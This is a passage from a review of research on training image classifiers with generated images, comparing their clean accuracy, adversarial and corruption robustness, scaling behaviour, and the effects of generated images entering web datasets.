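More training images and better prompts did little to make the clones resist attacks. With class names as prompts, increasing the ViT-B clone's training set from 1 million to 16 million images raised its clean accuracy from 44% to 51%, but the share of that accuracy it kept rose only from 14% to 17% under FGSM and from 39% to 42% on corrupted images. At 16 million images, captions and varied templates gave almost the same result under attack (17% and 18%), although templates helped considerably with corruptions.

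Singh and colleagues also compared CLIP models trained on real images alone with CLIP models trained on a mixture of real and generated images. These are the results for 371 million captions.

| Measure | Real | Generated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66% | 55% | 66% |
| Share of accuracy kept under FGSM | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Share kept on corrupted images | 52% | 31% | 52% |
| Share of decisions based on shape | 52% | 58% | 60% |
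| Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The paper recommends the mixture as the best choice for robustness. In this comparison, it improved calibration and increased the preference for shape, but accuracy under attack and on corrupted images was no better than with real data alone. With 64 million captions, models trained on the mixture kept slightly more of their accuracy on corrupted images than models trained on real images (46% against 44%), and there was again no difference under FGSM.

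### Scaling and shifted test sets

Fan and colleagues tested 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance, then trained classifiers on up to 64 million generated images. Up to about 4 million images, the test loss L followed a power law,

L ∝ (1/D)^k,

where D is the number of training images and k measures how quickly more images help. If k were 0.2, for example, doubling the training set would lower the loss by about 13%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, k was smaller for generated images than for real ones, mainly because the generators could not draw some classes correctly. Beyond 4 million images, the gains slowed. A larger network kept improving up to about 8 million, so part of the limit came from the classifier.

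The results on shifted test sets depended on the type of shift. All the generated images in this table come from Stable Diffusion with a guidance setting of 2.

| Training images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million real | 66.7% | 15.6% | 29.4% | 40.3% |
| 1 million generated, 80 templates | 40.4% | 5.1% | 33.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 million generated, 80 templates | 47.4% | 9.5% | 42.6% | 66.4% |
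| 64 million generated, 80 templates | 49.6% | 11.5% | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| 64 million generated, captions | 55.0% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 53.2% |

With the templates, models trained on a million generated images were more accurate on sketches and renditions than models trained on a million photographs. Adding more generated images widened the lead, but most of the increase came by 4 million images. On ImageNet-V2, even 64 million generated images gave accuracy more than ten points below that from a million photographs. This matches the earlier results from adding generated images to real ones, and some of the 80 templates are again for drawings and other renditions. The captions gave higher accuracy than the templates on ImageNet-V2 and lower accuracy on sketches, probably because they describe ImageNet's own photographs.

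A large training set did not compensate for poor settings. With class names as prompts and the default guidance of 7.5, a model trained on 64 million images reached only 28.9% accuracy on ImageNet-R. A model trained on Sariyildiz and colleagues' clone of the full ImageNet, which used definitions in its prompts, also scored lower on sketches than a standard ResNet-50, at 16.6% against 24.1%.

### Newer generators

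Newer generators have not narrowed the gap in clean accuracy. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers trained on images from different generators. The last column shows each classifier's accuracy on new images from its own generator.

| Training images | Real test images | Test images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.0% | – |
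| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen images learned its task, since it was almost perfect on new Qwen images. But that task was much easier than recognizing photographs, which the paper attributes to the classes being easier to separate in generated images.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the attack and corruption tests on classifiers trained only on images from these newer generators. The robustness of these classifiers is therefore unknown, but one that recognizes only 9.9% of unaltered photographs is unlikely to do well on altered ones.

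### Generated images that enter web datasets unnoticed

People may also train on generated images unintentionally. Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, simulated this by replacing part of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion images made from simple prompts such as "A photo of African elephant". As a control, they replaced the same share with real web photographs from the WebVision dataset. The table gives results for a ResNet-50.

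| Share replaced | Clean, generated | Clean, WebVision | ImageNet-R, generated | ImageNet-R, WebVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 75.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% | 35.0% | 41.5% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| All | 15.7% | 61.3% | – | – |

A moderate share of generated images reduced clean accuracy only slightly, and much of the loss also occurred with real web photographs. The two sources differed more clearly on ImageNet-R, where web photographs improved accuracy and generated images reduced it. Hataya and colleagues conclude that generated images harm robustness, but accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by less than clean accuracy at every share of generated images, so the classifiers may just have been weaker overall. The prompts were also only for photographs, which may be why the gains seen elsewhere on renditions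 did not appear.

Replacing photographs with generated images changes the training set in two ways, because it removes photographs and adds generated images. When Hataya and colleagues kept all the photographs and added generated images equal to 20%, 40% or 80% of ImageNet, clean accuracy was 75.7%, 74.9% and 75.0%, respectively, so the additions did not help but did little harm. With only 5% of the photographs, filling the rest of the training set with generated images raised accuracy from 44.7% to 52.1%, while filling it with WebVision photographs raised accuracy to 61.4%.

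Removing the generated images afterwards would be difficult. Simple detectors trained on a network's features were right about 85% of the time, so they would miss many generated images and discard many real ones. Pretraining without labels was less sensitive to the generated images. An MAE network with a final layer trained on labelled images reached 43.9% clean accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet and 42.5% after pretraining on the mixture with 80% generated images.

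This kind of contamination differs from model collapse, in which successive generators train on the output of earlier ones and gradually lose rare kinds of image. In the classifier experiments, one generator's errors affect only the classifier trained on its images. Hataya and colleagues also trained a new generator on the contaminated data, but for only one round. As the generated share rose from zero to 100%, the new generator's precision rose from 0.67 to 0.83 and its recall fell from 0.64 to 0.36, so its images looked more like real ones but covered less of the variety in real images. Repeated rounds could make this loss worse, but that was not tested.

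### Why adversarial training gives a different result

The clones can be weak under attack even though adding generated images improves adversarial training, because the two kinds of experiment minimize different losses. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a logit 2 higher than the other class's on a generated image of a frog, and a small perturbation can make it 1 lower. Ordinary training uses the loss on the unaltered image, log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13, which leaves little to correct. Adversarial training uses the loss on the perturbed image, log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31, which is about ten times as large, so it keeps changing the weights until the classifier withstands the perturbation.

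Ordinary training on photographs does not give strong protection against adversarial attacks either. PGD with a perturbation limit of only 1/255 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on real images from 80.12% to 16.71%.

The studies that Siedel and colleagues cite for improved adversarial robustness also differ in that they added generated images to real ones, while Singh and colleagues mostly tested models trained on generated images instead of real ones. Singh and colleagues tested a mixture only for CLIP, with ordinary training, and it did not improve robustness to FGSM attacks.
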